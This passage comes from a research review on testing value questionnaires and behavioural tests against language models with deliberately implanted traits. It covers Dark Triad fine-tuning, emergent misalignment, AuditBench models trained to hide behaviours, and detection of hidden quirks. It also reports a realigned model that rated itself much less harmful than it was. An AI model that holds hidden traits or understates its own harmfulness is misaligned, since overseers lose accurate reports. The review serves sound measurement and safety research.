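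Wang and colleagues also test cases where the quirk should be absent. One of their organisms favours a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. A model that diagnosed arthritis in everyone would also appear to have this quirk if tested only on women, so they gave the organism similar cases with the patient's sex changed or removed. The equivalent test for a value uses situations where the value isn't at stake. For example, a model that puts privacy first should withhold a patient's file but still share a bus timetable.

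All of these checks score what a model says or does, so they are value instruments too and can make the same mistakes as the instrument under test. Suppose ten models pass a check for kindness, but two have only learned to write kind phrases. A perfect instrument would identify only the other eight, so its sensitivity would appear to be 0.8. A questionnaire that responds to kind phrases would make the same mistake as the check, flag all ten, and appear to have perfect sensitivity.

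The experiment by Arora and colleagues is open to this problem, because the same language model labelled the values in the training data and counted them in the trained models' writing. People also reviewed 100 answers for each value. At least one of three reviewers saw the labelled value in 99% of the answers for violence, but in only 54% for curiosity and 38% for empathy. Yet after prompting and training at the usual setting of $\beta$, the labelling model found empathy in 71% of responses, a higher share than for any other target value. Arora and colleagues suggest that people overlook empathy because they expect it of every assistant. If so, the reviewers and the labelling model apply different standards for empathy, and the 71% shows only that the implant worked by the labelling model's standard.

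Researchers can reduce the circularity but not remove it. One precaution is to test for the value in situations unlike the training material. Brazilek and Tidmarsh did this with questions on farming, urban planning and fictional species that don't appear in their training documents. However, they developed the questions alongside the training experiments, so the test and the implant may have been adjusted to suit each other.

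A target that researchers can calculate is better still. The Qalvori Charter yields exactly one correct crew for any run that has a qualified bidder, so Baines and colleagues could score choices without a judge or any opinion about what is fair. Kindness has no such formula, but researchers still know what each copy trained on without having to measure anything. If one copy trained on material in favour of kindness and another on material against it, an instrument should at least rank the first higher on kindness.

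It also helps to use several checks that could fail for different reasons. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 practice assignments (2%) with ones in which the clerk chose the cheapest crew over the Charter's. After this change, the Charter copy followed the Charter 13% of the time, down from 90%. In conversation it was hardly distinguishable from the earlier version. Both had learned the Charter's clauses, and they claimed at similar rates to prefer rules to profit. A check based on conversation would have passed both, so a behavioural test that found no attachment to the Charter in the later one would have seemed faulty.

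Baines and colleagues also varied how much more the Charter's crew cost. The first version kept choosing that crew as the price rose, while the second chose it less and less often. This is a stricter check than asking which crew a model prefers when its choice costs no extra, and it would work for most values.

### Values that spread and values that fade

Training a model to hold one value can have unintended effects. In the experiment by Arora and colleagues, implanting creativity also produced a great deal of innovation, justice also produced fairness, and honesty also produced respect and transparency. Models with any of the fifteen values used more language that validated the user. Empathy, honesty and legality made models refuse harmful requests more often, while creativity increased compliance with such requests more than violence or deception did.

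Implanting one value may also change related ones, which complicates the test for discriminant validity. In that test, the scores for other values should stay mostly unchanged. If a model's fairness score rises after training on justice, the scale may not distinguish the two values, or the model may now favour both. The makers of an organism can tell which is true only if they check the neighbouring values as well as the one they meant to implant.

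Training can also implant a value only weakly. After trying to implant deception and violence, Arora and colleagues found deception in fewer than 10% of responses and violence in about 3%. Among models that already had some assistant training, the most common value after the deception implant was transparency. Earlier safety training may have limited the change. The training sets were also small (637 pairs for violence and 1,780 for deception), but size can't fully explain the results, because justice appeared in half of all responses after 3,590 pairs and engagement in only 2% after 8,899. The political topics probably matter too, since an essay on fascism or cryptocurrency gives a writer more reason to mention justice than to be engaging.

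Later training can weaken a value that was successfully implanted. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama model that had been trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. It scored 60.2% on the English questions of a later version of the animal compassion test. They then trained one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness and a second copy on 5,000 examples of programming. The first copy's score fell to 35.7%, while the second scored 65.2%, which was not significantly different from the original score. When asked about wild horses damaging a farm, the helpfulness-trained copy described culling and fencing and gave a budget. The programming-trained copy also proposed culling, but it mentioned the ethical difficulties and suggested fertility control and adoption.

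Seawell and colleagues think that helpfulness training interferes with compassion because both involve ethical judgement and opinions, whereas programming uses other parts of what the model has learned. A simpler explanation may be a general loss of quality, since the helpfulness-trained copy's score on the test's control questions also fell, from 56% to 22%. Every copy in the comparison started with the implant, so the results can't show whether helpfulness training would have lowered an ordinary Llama model's compassion score by as much. Programming training also lowered the compassion score when it used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and a reward score guides the changes. The programming-trained copy fell to 30.3% and the helpfulness-trained one to 15.4%.

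Implants can fade in other experiments too. In the earlier study by Brazilek and Tidmarsh, the advantage of documents over question-and-answer pairs disappeared after training on 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction-following. Baines and colleagues replaced the supervised practice assignments with reinforcement learning on a smaller model, and the Charter documents made much less difference to its choices (8%, compared with 34% after supervised practice). A variant that reasons in writing before it answers sometimes quoted the Charter word for word in its reasoning and still chose the cheapest crew. A manipulation check is therefore valid only for the exact version of the model that was checked. If researchers train the model further, they need to repeat the check before using the model to test an instrument.

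### Deep values and surface cues

A set of examples can also teach the wrong lesson. If every training answer that protects privacy is also formal in tone, a model could learn to be formal instead of to protect privacy and still fit the data perfectly. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested which lesson models draw from such examples. They described a user's past choices between pairs of AI tools, in which each value was paired with a superficial feature. For example, the user always chose a formal tool that avoided harm over an informal tool that served justice. The model then had to predict the user's choice between two new tools with the features swapped, so that the tool that avoided harm was informal and the one that served justice was formal.

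A model that had picked up the value would predict the first tool, and one that had picked up the style would predict the second. Across nine models and more than 100,000 predictions, the models followed the value only 30% of the time, and all nine scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Showing them forty examples instead of five made almost no difference. Explicitly telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the rate only to 33%, and letting them reason step by step lowered it to 25%. Tradition was the value they followed most often, at 51%.

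People who knew the user's preferred value could predict the user's choice between the original pairs of tools 91% of the time, so the values were recognisable in the descriptions. But those people didn't have to work out the value from examples, and they might not have beaten 50% if they had. When two explanations fit the evidence equally well, predicting from style is not a logical error. The study also trained no models. It put all the examples in the prompt and measured what models infer about somebody else's preferences, and fine-tuning a value into a model could work differently.

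It is still a good reason to separate values from surface features when building a training set. Both the privacy-protecting answers and the answers they compete with should vary in formality and length. The manipulation check should pair the value with features it didn't have in training. Wang and colleagues did something similar in their medical organisms by adding 500 training cases without the trigger to 1,500 with it, which helped the models learn when the bias should apply.

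Baines and colleagues tested generalisation within a single set of rules. The practice assignments demonstrated five of the Charter's seven clauses, and the models could learn the other two only from the midtraining documents. All the models, including the control, learned the five almost perfectly. On the other two, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air from 19% to 53% and a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. An organism that follows most of a charter may therefore follow the rest only weakly, in which case a low score on an instrument that tests the rest would be accurate.

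### Comparison with values from ordinary training

Even an implant that passes every check may be a poor stand-in for a value that a model acquired in ordinary training. *on model organisms 1*, an essay from a researcher on Arcadia's alignment team, points out that biologists use "model organism" for a normal animal, such as the laboratory mouse, that they study to learn about other animals. A mouse strain bred to develop cancer is instead a disease model, and its cancer may differ from human cancer in important ways. The essay also counts a language model as a disease model if researchers gave it a behaviour in order to study that behaviour. It proposes calling such models "trait models" and keeping "model organism" for models that went through realistic training from start to finish.

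The best evidence of an artificial difference comes from inside the models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 organisms trained on false beliefs, bad advice, a love of cats or a secret word. They ran each organism and its original on the same random web text and compared their activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The average difference over the first five words or word fragments was enough to reveal what the organism had been trained on. When they added a magnified copy of this difference to the cat-loving model's activations as it wrote a joke about a barista and a physicist, the joke included a "cozy cat coffee". An AI investigator with access to such clues identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% for an investigator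 that could only send prompts to the models, even with ten times as many attempts.

Ordinary assistant training left little or no trace of this kind. Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so the model does slightly better by always representing that subject. They tested this on organisms built on three different models. On average, removing the trace made the organisms worse at predicting their training texts for all three models, and better at predicting ordinary text for two of them. Mixing general text into the training data reduced the trace, but in one small Llama model it also weakened the implanted belief.

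Szablewski and colleagues studied how much the implanting method matters. They built 61 organisms from two small models, with three quirks: a preference for Italian food, a set of false beliefs about baking cakes, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training techniques. Six were supervised fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning on synthetic documents, and DPO, each with and without unrelated data. The seventh was a more realistic version of DPO, in which they added the quirk to the data for one stage of the model's original assistant training and reran that stage. They also made 96 distilled variants by training fresh models on answers from an organism or a prompted model.

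Organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the inspection tools did far better on some organisms than on others. The realistic technique usually produced some of the hardest cases. One tool identified the quirk 41% of the time in the trained organisms and 16% of the time in models distilled from them. Otherwise, the ranking of techniques changed with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. Adding unrelated data made the quirk easier to find about as often as it made it harder. So a tool's success on organisms from one recipe is weak evidence of how it would do on organisms from another.

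Wang and colleagues argue that part of this variation comes from damage. They propose three criteria for a good organism: it shows the target behaviour, it keeps the original model's knowledge and conversational ability, and its writing and activations look natural. All eleven earlier works that they reviewed reported the first, but none fully reported how well the organism could still hold an ordinary conversation. Their advice is to use DPO instead of supervised fine-tuning, to avoid adding chat data without a specific reason, and to blend the trained model with the original:

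$$W = (1-q)\,W_0 + q\,W_{\text{trained}},$$

where $W_0$ and $W_{\text{trained}}$ are the numbers that make up the two models and $q$ lies between 0 and 1. In one medical organism with a bias about age, the bias was as strong at $q = 0.8$ as in the undiluted version and dropped below the required level only at 0.6 or less. Medical accuracy and the naturalness of the model's reasoning improved along the way.

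The advice about chat data partly conflicts with Minder and colleagues' recommendation to add as much unrelated data as the implant can tolerate. Wang and colleagues found no activation traces to remove in their medical organisms, and the added chat data made the models' reasoning look less like the original model's. Neither recommendation is likely to hold for every organism. The link between damage and detection is only a correlation, and its direction varies. An inspection tool uncovered more about the racial bias in organisms that kept more medical knowledge, but less about the gender bias in organisms that kept more conversational ability.

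### What carries over to questionnaires and behavioural tests

Most of these studies tested tools that examine a model's internals, and their success rates don't apply to value instruments. A questionnaire has no access to activations, so a trace in them can't make it look better than it is unless the trace also affects what the model writes. In the experiments by Szablewski and colleagues, organisms with the same quirk should score similarly on a behavioural test with similar prompts, because the researchers matched them on that behaviour. It is an open question whether they would also score similarly on a questionnaire.

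Some of the problems do appear in the model's outputs. A language model that read ordinary replies from Szablewski and colleagues' organisms could rarely guess the quirk, but it did noticeably better with one group of submarine models that had trained on synthetic documents. Arcadia Alignment found a more extreme case among organisms from AuditBench, a collection of models trained to hide a behaviour. These organisms mentioned a fictional AI system or laboratory from their training documents in 15% of more than 18,000 responses. In a sample of those responses, 41% were unrelated to the prompt's topic, and about half of the unrelated ones described the organism's hidden behaviour as a documented fact. A test that scores free text could detect the implanted trait in such a model without measuring any tendency to act on it.

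Damage matters even more for tests that rely on choices. Arcadia Alignment asked organisms to choose between many pairs of outcomes and estimated how consistent their preferences were. Nearly all were less consistent than the models they came from, and many had become worse at following instructions. A forced-choice test needs a model that has consistent preferences and follows instructions. If the test misses a value in such an organism, the cause may be the organism's unstable preferences rather than a flaw in the test.

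Commenters on the note disputed how serious the damage is. One of the people who built AuditBench explained that they had trained the models without written reasoning, which probably accounts for some of the strange behaviour. Another argued that a model with a poetic character ought to follow precise instructions less well, and that the organisms were unusual but not broken. This commenter accepted that the loss of consistent preferences, the finding that matters most for value tests, might be real.

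Researchers should test each instrument on organisms made by several methods and report its sensitivity for each. At least one method should resemble ordinary training, such as midtraining or the realistic DPO of Szablewski and colleagues. Each organism should also pass tests of consistent choice and instruction-following before anyone counts a missed value against the instrument. Detecting a strong, narrow implant is weak evidence that an instrument works on ordinary models, partly because of spectrum bias, which also affects medical tests. Failure is more informative, because an instrument that can't detect a preference for privacy in an undamaged model trained on little else is unlikely to detect the fainter one a model might pick up from ordinary training.

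## Questionnaires given to models with trained-in traits

A questionnaire scores several traits at once, so one test can show both whether it detects an implanted trait (sensitivity) and whether it identifies which trait was implanted (discriminant validity). Questionnaires have mostly detected that a trait was implanted, but they have often identified the wrong one.

### Dark traits trained from questionnaire items

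Lulla and colleagues trained their organisms on questionnaire statements and then tested them with a different questionnaire. To implant Machiavellianism, they took 36 statements from two published scales, such as "It is wise to flatter important people", and paired each with the answer an extreme Machiavellian would give. They used 40 statements for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy, but dropped 20 of the psychopathy statements for the GPT models because these broke OpenAI's usage policies. They trained a fourth variant on all three sets. In each set, half the target answers were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", so a model couldn't fit the data just by agreeing. Each of these four "dark" variants had a "light" counterpart, trained on the same statements with the opposite answers. Training all eight variants from each of seven base models from OpenAI, Google and Meta produced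 56 organisms.

Each organism then took the Short Dark Triad five times. The table gives the dark variants' average scores on the questionnaire's five-point scales, and the brackets show the change from the unmodified models.

| Training target | Machiavellianism scale | Narcissism scale | Psychopathy scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified) | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellianism | 4.22 (+1.49) | 3.60 (+0.95) | 3.86 (+1.70) |
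| Narcissism | 3.81 (+1.08) | 3.69 (+1.04) | 3.36 (+1.20) |
| Psychopathy | 3.96 (+1.23) | 3.44 (+0.79) | 3.58 (+1.42) |
| All three | 3.99 (+1.26) | 3.76 (+1.11) | 3.57 (+1.41) |

Every score rose by more than three quarters of a point. The light variants' scores fell to an overall average of 1.89, below the unmodified models' score on any of the three scales. Since both groups saw the same statements in the same format, the difference must have come from the content of the answers. The questionnaire worked as a test of whether a model has dark traits at all.

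The questionnaire did much worse at showing which trait a model had. All four variants look Machiavellian on raw scores, including the ones trained for narcissism and psychopathy. All four look psychopathic when scored by their change from the unmodified models, including the one trained for Machiavellianism. Psychopathy scores rose most because they started lowest. Lulla and colleagues speculate that safety training suppresses psychopathy more than the other traits and that a little fine-tuning undoes this. A simpler explanation is that the training pushed most answers towards the same high level, which would raise the lowest scale most.

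Comparing the models with one another on a single scale helps a little. The models trained for Machiavellianism scored highest on the Machiavellianism scale. Those trained for narcissism scored higher on narcissism than the other two single-trait groups, though only 0.09 higher than the Machiavellian models. But the Machiavellian models scored higher on psychopathy than the models trained to be psychopathic. All these gaps are small compared with the standard deviations within each group, which ranged from about 0.6 to 1.3.

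The scale may be only part of the problem. The Machiavellianism and psychopathy training sets both train models to strongly agree that telling people what they want to hear is a good way to handle them. The researchers therefore taught the psychopathic models some Machiavellianism, which a perfect questionnaire would have detected. In people, the two traits are also more closely correlated with each other than either is with narcissism. Finding out whether the scale distinguishes the traits poorly or the implanted traits overlap would take a test that doesn't rely on questionnaires, and the study's behavioural tasks come closest to that.

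In the first task, the models read twenty moral dilemmas and decided whether to carry out a harmful act. In half of them, the harm is wrong even for someone who cares only about consequences. The unmodified models endorsed the harm in 22% of these cases, compared with 54% for the Machiavellian models, 50% for the psychopathic ones and 40% for the narcissistic ones. In the second task, the models had three chances to gain by misleading another player. The unmodified models lied 1.03 times on average, compared with 1.62 for the narcissistic models, 1.53 for the psychopathic ones and 1.43 for the Machiavellian ones. The training therefore changed answers to problems quite unlike the training statements, which is good evidence that the models had learned more than how to answer questionnaires.

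The tasks are hardly better than the questionnaire at telling the traits apart. All the dark variants moved in the same direction, and the models trained for strategic manipulation showed the smallest rise in lying. Lulla and colleagues see a match with people, because lying also predicted narcissism in their human sample. But their statistical model of human narcissism predicted new people's scores slightly worse than guessing the average (a cross-validated $R^2$ of −0.09), so there is little human pattern to match. An empathy questionnaire gave a more specific result, with the narcissistic models rising from 3.62 to 4.16 on its scale for understanding other people's feelings while the Machiavellian models stayed at 3.63. The rise could be boasting, since the narcissism set trains a model to agree that it is an extraordinary person.

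These tasks are also questionable measures of behaviour, because the models answered each one with a single number, as they did on the questionnaire. Their training examples included a system prompt telling them to simulate personality profiles for research, so they may have learned to play a part. The researchers report that the finished models were poor at following other instructions, which makes any test result harder to interpret.

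### Values trained from survey answers

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, tried to change one of a model's values without changing the others. They wrote 594 short first-person descriptions covering Schwartz's ten values, such as one about setting high standards and working hard to meet them. They then asked three small open models to rate each description from 1 to 6. For each value, they trained a copy of the model to answer 1 to every description of that value and to repeat its original ratings for the other nine. They trained a matched control on the same prompts with all the original ratings.

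On descriptions that the models had not seen in training, ratings of the target value fell by an average of 2.26 points in Falcon3 7B, 2.39 in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.57 in Qwen3 8B. Ratings of the other values moved by an average of only 0.31, 0.56 and 0.18. The change looks far more confined to the target than in the Dark Triad result, but the two results aren't comparable. Lulla and colleagues left the other traits free to move, whereas Nie and colleagues produced the separation between values by explicitly training each model to keep its other ratings where they were. The averages could also hide a large change in one value. If one of the nine other values had moved by nearly three points and the rest not at all, the average would still be about 0.3.

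In 27 of the 30 trained models, the target rating fell by at least 1.5 points. The three exceptions were the models trained to devalue hedonism, where the rating fell by 0.58 in Llama and 0.30 in Qwen, and did not fall in Falcon. Hedonism accounted for only about 2% of the test items, and if the training set had the same proportions, the models may have seen too few examples for the implant to work. All three hedonism models did move in the expected direction on the behavioural test, which hints that the implant worked, but only 20 test cases concerned hedonism.

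For that behavioural test, Nie and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, the poster has just got out of debt and refuses a large loan to a struggling friend. Someone who values security would side with the poster, and someone who doesn't might say that helping the friend should come first. GPT-4o labelled each post with its main value and with the verdicts to expect from people who hold that value strongly or weakly, and two human annotators found most of a sample of the labels reasonable. The researchers then calculated how far the trained model's verdicts had moved from the control's:

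$$PG = \sum_i w_i\,(p_i^{\text{trained}} - p_i^{\text{control}}).$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of each of three verdicts (in the wrong, not in the wrong, neutral). The weight $w_i$ is 1 for the verdict expected from someone who holds the value weakly, −1 for the verdict expected from someone who holds it strongly, and 0.5 for the third. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the strong verdict to the weak one gives a gain of 20.

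The average gain was 5.1 for Falcon, 10.6 for Llama and 18.5 for Qwen. Of the seven values with enough posts to judge, five moved in the intended direction in all three models. But the size of the survey change poorly predicted the size of the behavioural change. Training against security lowered the security rating by about three points in every model, while the behavioural gain was 61 in Qwen, 12 in Llama and 11 in Falcon.

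The clearest mismatch is in conformity, where ratings fell by 1.9 to 3.1 points but verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction in all three models. Nie and colleagues noticed that three quarters of their conformity descriptions used words of restraint, such as "follow", "obey" and "respect", while descriptions of most other values were more often about doing something. When they rewrote the conformity descriptions in more active language and trained again, the gains became positive in all three models (between 2.0 and 3.6). Rewriting the descriptions of three other values in more static language reduced their gains. So whether training a value through a survey changes behaviour depends partly on the survey's wording.

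Nie and colleagues report each model's verdicts only on posts about its own target value, so a model that had become harsher on everyone would also do well on posts like the one about the loan, where the low-security verdict goes against the poster. Testing the security model on posts about benevolence would have shown whether this was happening. Their second behavioural test, a set of text adventure games called MACHIAVELLI, does allow one such comparison. Models trained against achievement scored 3 to 10 points lower in the games. Among the models trained against power, Qwen's score rose by 7 points and the other two fell by 2 and 5.

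### When the test resembles the training

Both studies train on questionnaire answers and test with a questionnaire, which makes their success partly circular. A model that has learned to answer 1 to sentences about security can give the same answer to a new one just by recognising the topic. Nie and colleagues used the same prompt templates in training and testing. Lulla and colleagues correctly stress that the Short Dark Triad shares no items with their training sets, but the narcissism set has nearly the same wording on two of its subjects, hating to be the centre of attention and being embarrassed by compliments.

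Using new sentences rules out pure memorisation, but two measures can still agree because they share a method, a problem that Campbell and Fiske described. The training here instils a disposition to give certain ratings, and the test measures ratings. It therefore doesn't show whether the same questionnaire could detect a value that a model had acquired from ordinary text without rating scales.

Putting the trait in a prompt makes the test even more circular. *MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI-2), a clinical questionnaire of 567 true-or-false statements. The prompts described 100 imaginary characters by their jobs and hobbies, and added one psychological trait at one of three strengths. For depression, the character takes a negative view of their own prospects and abilities in the strong version, has a passive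 attitude in the weak version, and calls themselves a positive person in the opposite version. The researchers did this for fifteen scales and checked whether each score moved in the intended direction.

In the large instruction-trained models used for this check, it did so 98% to 100% of the time for the strong descriptions and 95% to 97% for the opposite ones. Smaller models were about two percentage points less accurate, and models without instruction training about four. These success rates are the highest of any study in this section, but probably the least informative. The model reads that a character is gloomy and then says whether a gloomy statement applies to that character, which is close to a reading comprehension exercise. The accuracy figure also counts only the scale that matches the description, so it would have been just as high if the depressed characters had come out equally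 anxious, angry and antisocial.

Falcon-7B Instruct, one of the models in the study, answered "true" to 96% of the statements. Before the researchers had added any trait, it scored well above the average for language models on 13 of the 15 scales, so it would have appeared anxious, depressed, cynical and antisocial. Vasiliuk and colleagues excluded the model based on the MMPI's built-in checks for people who agree with everything or contradict themselves. A value questionnaire for language models should have similar checks.

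### Harmful models that rate themselves

The circularity largely disappears when the training data contain no self-descriptions. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad answer can make it harmful in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, produced this effect in three sizes of GPT-4.1 by training them on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then realigned the models with further training on correct answers or secure code, and neither round of training included descriptions of the models.

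At each stage, the researchers asked the models to rate themselves in four formats. The models chose between words such as "harmless" and "harmful", gave a number, rated statements, and followed a rule under which harmless agents answer in one language and harmful agents in another. The researchers also gave the models 320 provocative prompts, such as a request for a cruel insult, and had a language model score the replies for harm. In the table, both measures run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

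| Model and training data | Harm after bad data | Self-rated harm after bad data | Harm after realignment | Self-rated harm after realignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, trivia | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, trivia | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, trivia | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1, code | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, code | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
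| GPT-4.1 nano, code | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

The unmodified models scored between 0.07 and 0.08 for harm and rated themselves between 0.00 and 0.06. All six misaligned models rated themselves clearly more harmful, so the self-ratings reflected a change that nobody had trained the models to report. Across all fifteen models, self-rated and measured harm had a rank correlation of 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that developers could usefully ask models about their own safety in addition to running other tests.

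The results for the realigned models are a reason to be cautious about self-ratings. The nano model trained on trivia was nearly as harmful after realignment as before (0.60 against 0.73), but its self-rated harm dropped from 0.63 to 0.17. A developer who relied on the self-rating would have thought the problem mostly solved. With the mini model trained on code, measured harm fell while self-rated harm rose. Part of the mismatch may come from the scoring, because the researchers generated ten replies to each prompt and counted only the worst. A model that is usually harmless but occasionally very harmful could reasonably give itself a low rating. But the unmodified models' measured harm was only 0.07 under the same scoring.

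The self-ratings were also not very specific. After the trivia training, the models rated themselves as more unhelpful, dishonest, misaligned, feared, harmful and evil, with averages from 0.52 to 0.79. Some of this was accurate, since the models gave false answers and harmful advice. But a model that had only learned to pick the worse of two words would produce the same pattern.

A standard questionnaire, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, did worse. It asks how well statements about care, equality, loyalty and similar concerns describe the respondent. Vaugrante and colleagues scored it from −0.5 to +0.5. Negative scores are on the moral side, which the unmodified models favour when they describe themselves. Trivia training moved the average from −0.17 to +0.09, as expected for a model turned harmful, but code training moved it to −0.29, which would suggest that training on insecure code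 had made the models more moral. The researchers blame ambiguous items. Indiscriminate agreement could be another reason, because the full-size code model scored between −0.29 and −0.47 on all six foundations, roughly what a model would get by agreeing with nearly every statement.

### Telling one trait from another

The most careful test of discriminant validity comes from *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studies beliefs about the self. These aren't values, but they raise the same measurement problem. The paper draws on the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes how a person reacts, copes and explains events. Wu, Li and colleagues trained ten open models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each set of reactions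 reflected one of six beliefs (worthless, unlovable or incapable, and their opposites, worthy, lovable and capable) but almost never named it.

The test was a new questionnaire of 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. The model's choice was the reply with the highest average log-probability per token (a word or word fragment),

$$S(a) = \frac{\log P(a_1 \mid q) + \log P(a_2 \mid q, a_1) + \dots + \log P(a_n \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})}{n},$$

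where $q$ is the situation and question, and $a_1$ to $a_n$ are the tokens of the reply $a$. Nine clinically trained raters who didn't know the key matched 79.5% of the replies to the intended belief, so the distinctions were real ones for people. The main analysis used only the parts of the questionnaire that ask about something other than immediate reactions, such as how the model would cope or why an event happened.

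In those parts, the models chose the trained belief on 31% to 41% of items, up from 16.7%. Among choices of the three beliefs on the same side, negative or positive, the trained belief got 46% to 52%. A general shift towards gloom or cheerfulness would have given each belief a third. For five of the six beliefs, choices of the trained belief increased the most. The exception was "unlovable", where choices of "worthless" rose more. Of the negative beliefs, these were also the two that the clinicians confused most often.

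Wu and colleagues then gave two of the models established rating scales for self-esteem, loneliness, self-efficacy and neuroticism. The ratings moved in the direction of the training, positive or negative, but mostly didn't show which belief had been implanted. The scale that matched the implanted belief changed most for none of the three pairs of beliefs in Llama 3.1 8B and for one in Qwen3 8B. A different scoring method that the researchers added afterwards raised this to two out of three in both models. So the same organisms looked distinct when forced to choose between equally gloomy or equally cheerful replies, but nearly indistinguishable on ordinary ratings. The implants can't explain that difference, so the rating format is a likely cause of the result in the Dark Triad study too. A model that rates one unpleasant statement at a time can endorse them all. Some numerical reports of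 preference, like forced choices, require a comparison because they ask a model to weigh one good against another.

However, when Wu and colleagues subtracted how probable each reply was after the bare prompt "Say something.", the forced-choice shift in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 22 points to 6 and no longer clearly favoured the trained belief over others on the same side. Most of the effect was a tendency to produce certain sentences whatever the situation, which could reflect either a general belief about oneself or a habit of speech. The models' judgements about an imaginary person called Jordan, who appeared nowhere in the training data, also changed about as much as their judgements about themselves. If the questionnaire had covered only the self, researchers would have mistaken a low opinion of people in general for low self-esteem.

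The models' behaviour suggests that they learned more than a habit of speech, at least for two of the three pairs. Models trained on "incapable" reactions chose "I don't know" on factual questions more often than their "capable" counterparts, and 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both versions could answer correctly. Models trained on "worthless" reactions were less likely to state a need of their own. The researchers predicted both effects before running the tasks, and each was largest for the predicted pair in all five sets of models they tried. "Unlovable" had no clear counterpart in behaviour, and several other measures, such as trust and stated confidence, simply followed the positive or negative direction of the training.

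Wu and colleagues also tried describing a belief in the prompt instead of training it in, and the questionnaire answers again moved towards that belief. But when they controlled for similarity in meaning between the texts, the part of the change specific to the belief disappeared (its coefficient fell from 0.28 to 0.02). When the belief was trained in, that part remained under the same control. This makes it more likely that the near-perfect accuracy in *MindShift* reflects a match between the description and the test statements.

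Sensitivity was high in all the studies that trained the models. The matching score rose on average for every dark trait, moved by at least 1.5 points in 27 of the 30 survey-trained models, and rose in all six misaligned models and all ten models trained on reactions. But the implants were strong, and some of the training data closely resembled the test. Comparing a trained model with the unmodified one can also exaggerate the effect. Wu and colleagues trained extra copies on emotionally neutral reactions to the same events, and these copies chose "worthy" replies 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before, although this training was not meant to implant that belief. Models trained to hold the belief exceeded the neutral copies by only 5 to 17 points. None of these studies set a cut-off score and counted how many matched controls crossed it, so their false positive rates are unknown.

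## Trained-in preference weights compared with choices and self-reports

Nobody knows exactly how psychopathic the models trained on psychopathy statements became, so their questionnaire scores are hard to judge. A preference made up of a few numbers is easier to check. Trainers can choose the numbers, work out from the model's choices which numbers it learned, ask the model to state them, and compare all three.

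### Targets, choices and reports

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) used this design with everyday purchases. They invented 100 buyers, each with one kind of purchase to make. Macbeth, for instance, chooses between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. Each buyer's options differ on the same five attributes, and the researchers drew a random target weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. The training data contained the choices a buyer with those weights would make, but not the weights themselves.

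The table shows one such choice, with invented numbers and three attributes instead of five. Each difference is flat A's figure minus flat B's, divided by the attribute's range.

| Attribute | Range | Flat A | Flat B | Difference $d_i$ | Target weight $w_i$ | $w_i d_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area (m²) | 40 to 140 | 120 | 70 | +0.5 | −40 | −20 |
| Noise (dB) | 30 to 70 | 38 | 50 | −0.3 | −100 | +30 |
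| Ceiling height (m) | 2.4 to 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.1 | −0.5 | +60 | −30 |

The last column adds up to −20, so this Macbeth chooses flat B. Most people would probably prefer A, which is larger and quieter, but he likes small flats with high ceilings.

A single choice shows only that the total was negative. To estimate the weights that a trained model uses, researchers collect many choices and fit a logistic regression, which assumes that

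$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(\beta_1 d_1+\beta_2 d_2+\beta_3 d_3)\right)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ln\frac{P(A)}{1-P(A)} = \beta_1 d_1+\beta_2 d_2+\beta_3 d_3.$$

When two flats differ in only one attribute, that attribute's coefficient can be calculated by hand. If flat A is larger by half the range and the model picks it 27% of the time, then $\ln(0.27/0.73) \approx -0.995$, and dividing by the difference of 0.5 gives $\beta_1 \approx -1.99$. If the model picks A 8% of the time when A is noisier by half the range, and 82% of the time when its ceiling is higher by half the range, the other two coefficients are −4.88 and +3.03. Rescaling all three so that the largest has magnitude 100 gives −41, −100 and +62, close to the targets. In the real experiments all the attributes differ at once, and the regression finds the coefficients that best account for the choices as a whole. *Superficial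 Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) uses the same kind of regression to find which attribute contributed most to each choice.

For the self-report, Plunkett and colleagues started a new conversation, showed the model a pair of options and asked how heavily it had weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. They told it not to state its decision. The model therefore couldn't work out the weights by looking back at its own choices.

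### Results for GPT-4o

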